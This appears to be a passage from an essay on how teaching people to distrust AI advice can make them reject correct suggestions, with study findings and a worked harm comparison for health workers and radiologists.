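Students can also reject good advice. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) found that students ignored a correct suggestion and then answered wrongly in 46 of 315 quiz conversations with ChatGPT, more often than they followed an incorrect one. This does not show that the students were too suspicious, because an aid that is usually right gives people many more chances to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. For the same reason, a course that made students reject even a slightly larger share of correct suggestions could lead to many more wrong answers.

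### What the training studies could have missed

Most studies of failure training were not designed to detect overcorrection. In the Berlin experiments, Reichenbach and colleagues focused on how much students checked, how far they trusted AFIRA and whether they followed a false diagnosis. Their results do not show how often students rejected a correct diagnosis. Such rejections were probably rare, because a student who opened the right readings would have seen that AFIRA was right. But this reasoning does not extend to tasks without easy, decisive checks, such as judging an AI's opinion on a blurred scan.

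The trial of AI-trained physicians did not count rejections of sound advice either, and some research on explanations has the same gap. Blanchard and colleagues' table of earlier studies includes a maze-solving experiment whose listed outcome is whether people accepted the AI's incorrect predictions. Someone who rejected every prediction, including the correct ones, would get a perfect score on that measure.

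Clerc and colleagues recommend testing AI lessons by what pupils do as well as what they report, but their workshop study did not count how often pupils adopted right and wrong answers. In Bo and colleagues' study, which counted both, a reminder to verify advice showed no sign of causing overcorrection on the law-school questions.

Puppart and Aru found a small and uncertain improvement in how pupils handled wrong solutions after a short lesson, but taught pupils also rejected almost twice as large a share of the right solutions as untaught pupils did. Recording only responses to wrong solutions would have hidden this harm.

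Half of ChatGPT's solutions in that experiment were wrong, which makes rejecting its answers look less harmful than it usually would be. If the same pupils used a chatbot that was right in 90 of 100 cases, and their rates of rejection stayed the same, the taught pupils would reject 33 of the 90 right answers and the untaught pupils 17. The lesson would therefore lead pupils to reject 16 more right answers but less than one more wrong answer (5.1 compared with 4.4). This is not a forecast, because pupils might well trust a better chatbot more. But researchers who use many planted errors should work out what their results would mean at the real system's error rate.

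### When losing good advice is an acceptable price

Some people would accept considerable overcorrection in high-stakes work. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues for this in the case of ASHAs, the community health workers who visit families in India. A worker who rejects a chatbot's correct answer falls back on her training, supervisors and peers, so at worst the chatbot hasn't helped her, whereas a worker who acts on an incorrect answer may give the wrong dose.

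The hundred cases can show when this argument works. Let H be the harm when the user follows a wrong answer from the aid, and h the harm when the user makes a mistake of their own. Accepting everything produces ten errors of the first kind, or 10H. Overriding 30 cases at random leaves seven of those and adds nine mistakes by the user, for a total of 7H + 9h. Random suspicion is therefore better only if

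3H > 9h, or H > 3h

A wrong dose could easily be more than three times as harmful as a delay while the health worker asks her supervisor. But a radiologist who dismisses a correct AI finding may miss a tumour, which harms the patient as much as if the AI had missed it. If H and h are equal, random suspicion raises the total harm from 10 to 16. The argument also fails if the user has nobody to ask, or if the aid mainly gives urgent warnings and ignoring a true one is the user's worst possible mistake.

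When H is more than three times h, ignoring the aid in all 100 cases is better than random suspicion. The user would make 30 mistakes but none from following the aid, and 30h is less than 7H + 9h. So if general distrust is worthwhile, the employer would do even better to take the aid away, at least for decisions where following a wrong answer is this harmful.

The selective user, who overrides six wrong answers and four right ones, causes total harm of 4H + 3h. This is less harm than accepting everything would cause, even if H and h are equal, and less than taking the aid away would cause, unless H is more than 6.75 times h.

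A health worker can often check a chatbot's answer before she acts on it. If she looks up the dose and finds that the chatbot was right, she loses a few minutes but keeps the good advice. High stakes are therefore a stronger reason to check advice than to reject it. They justify rejecting advice when nobody can check it in time, the usual way of working is safe, and a wrong answer could do much more harm than going without a right one.
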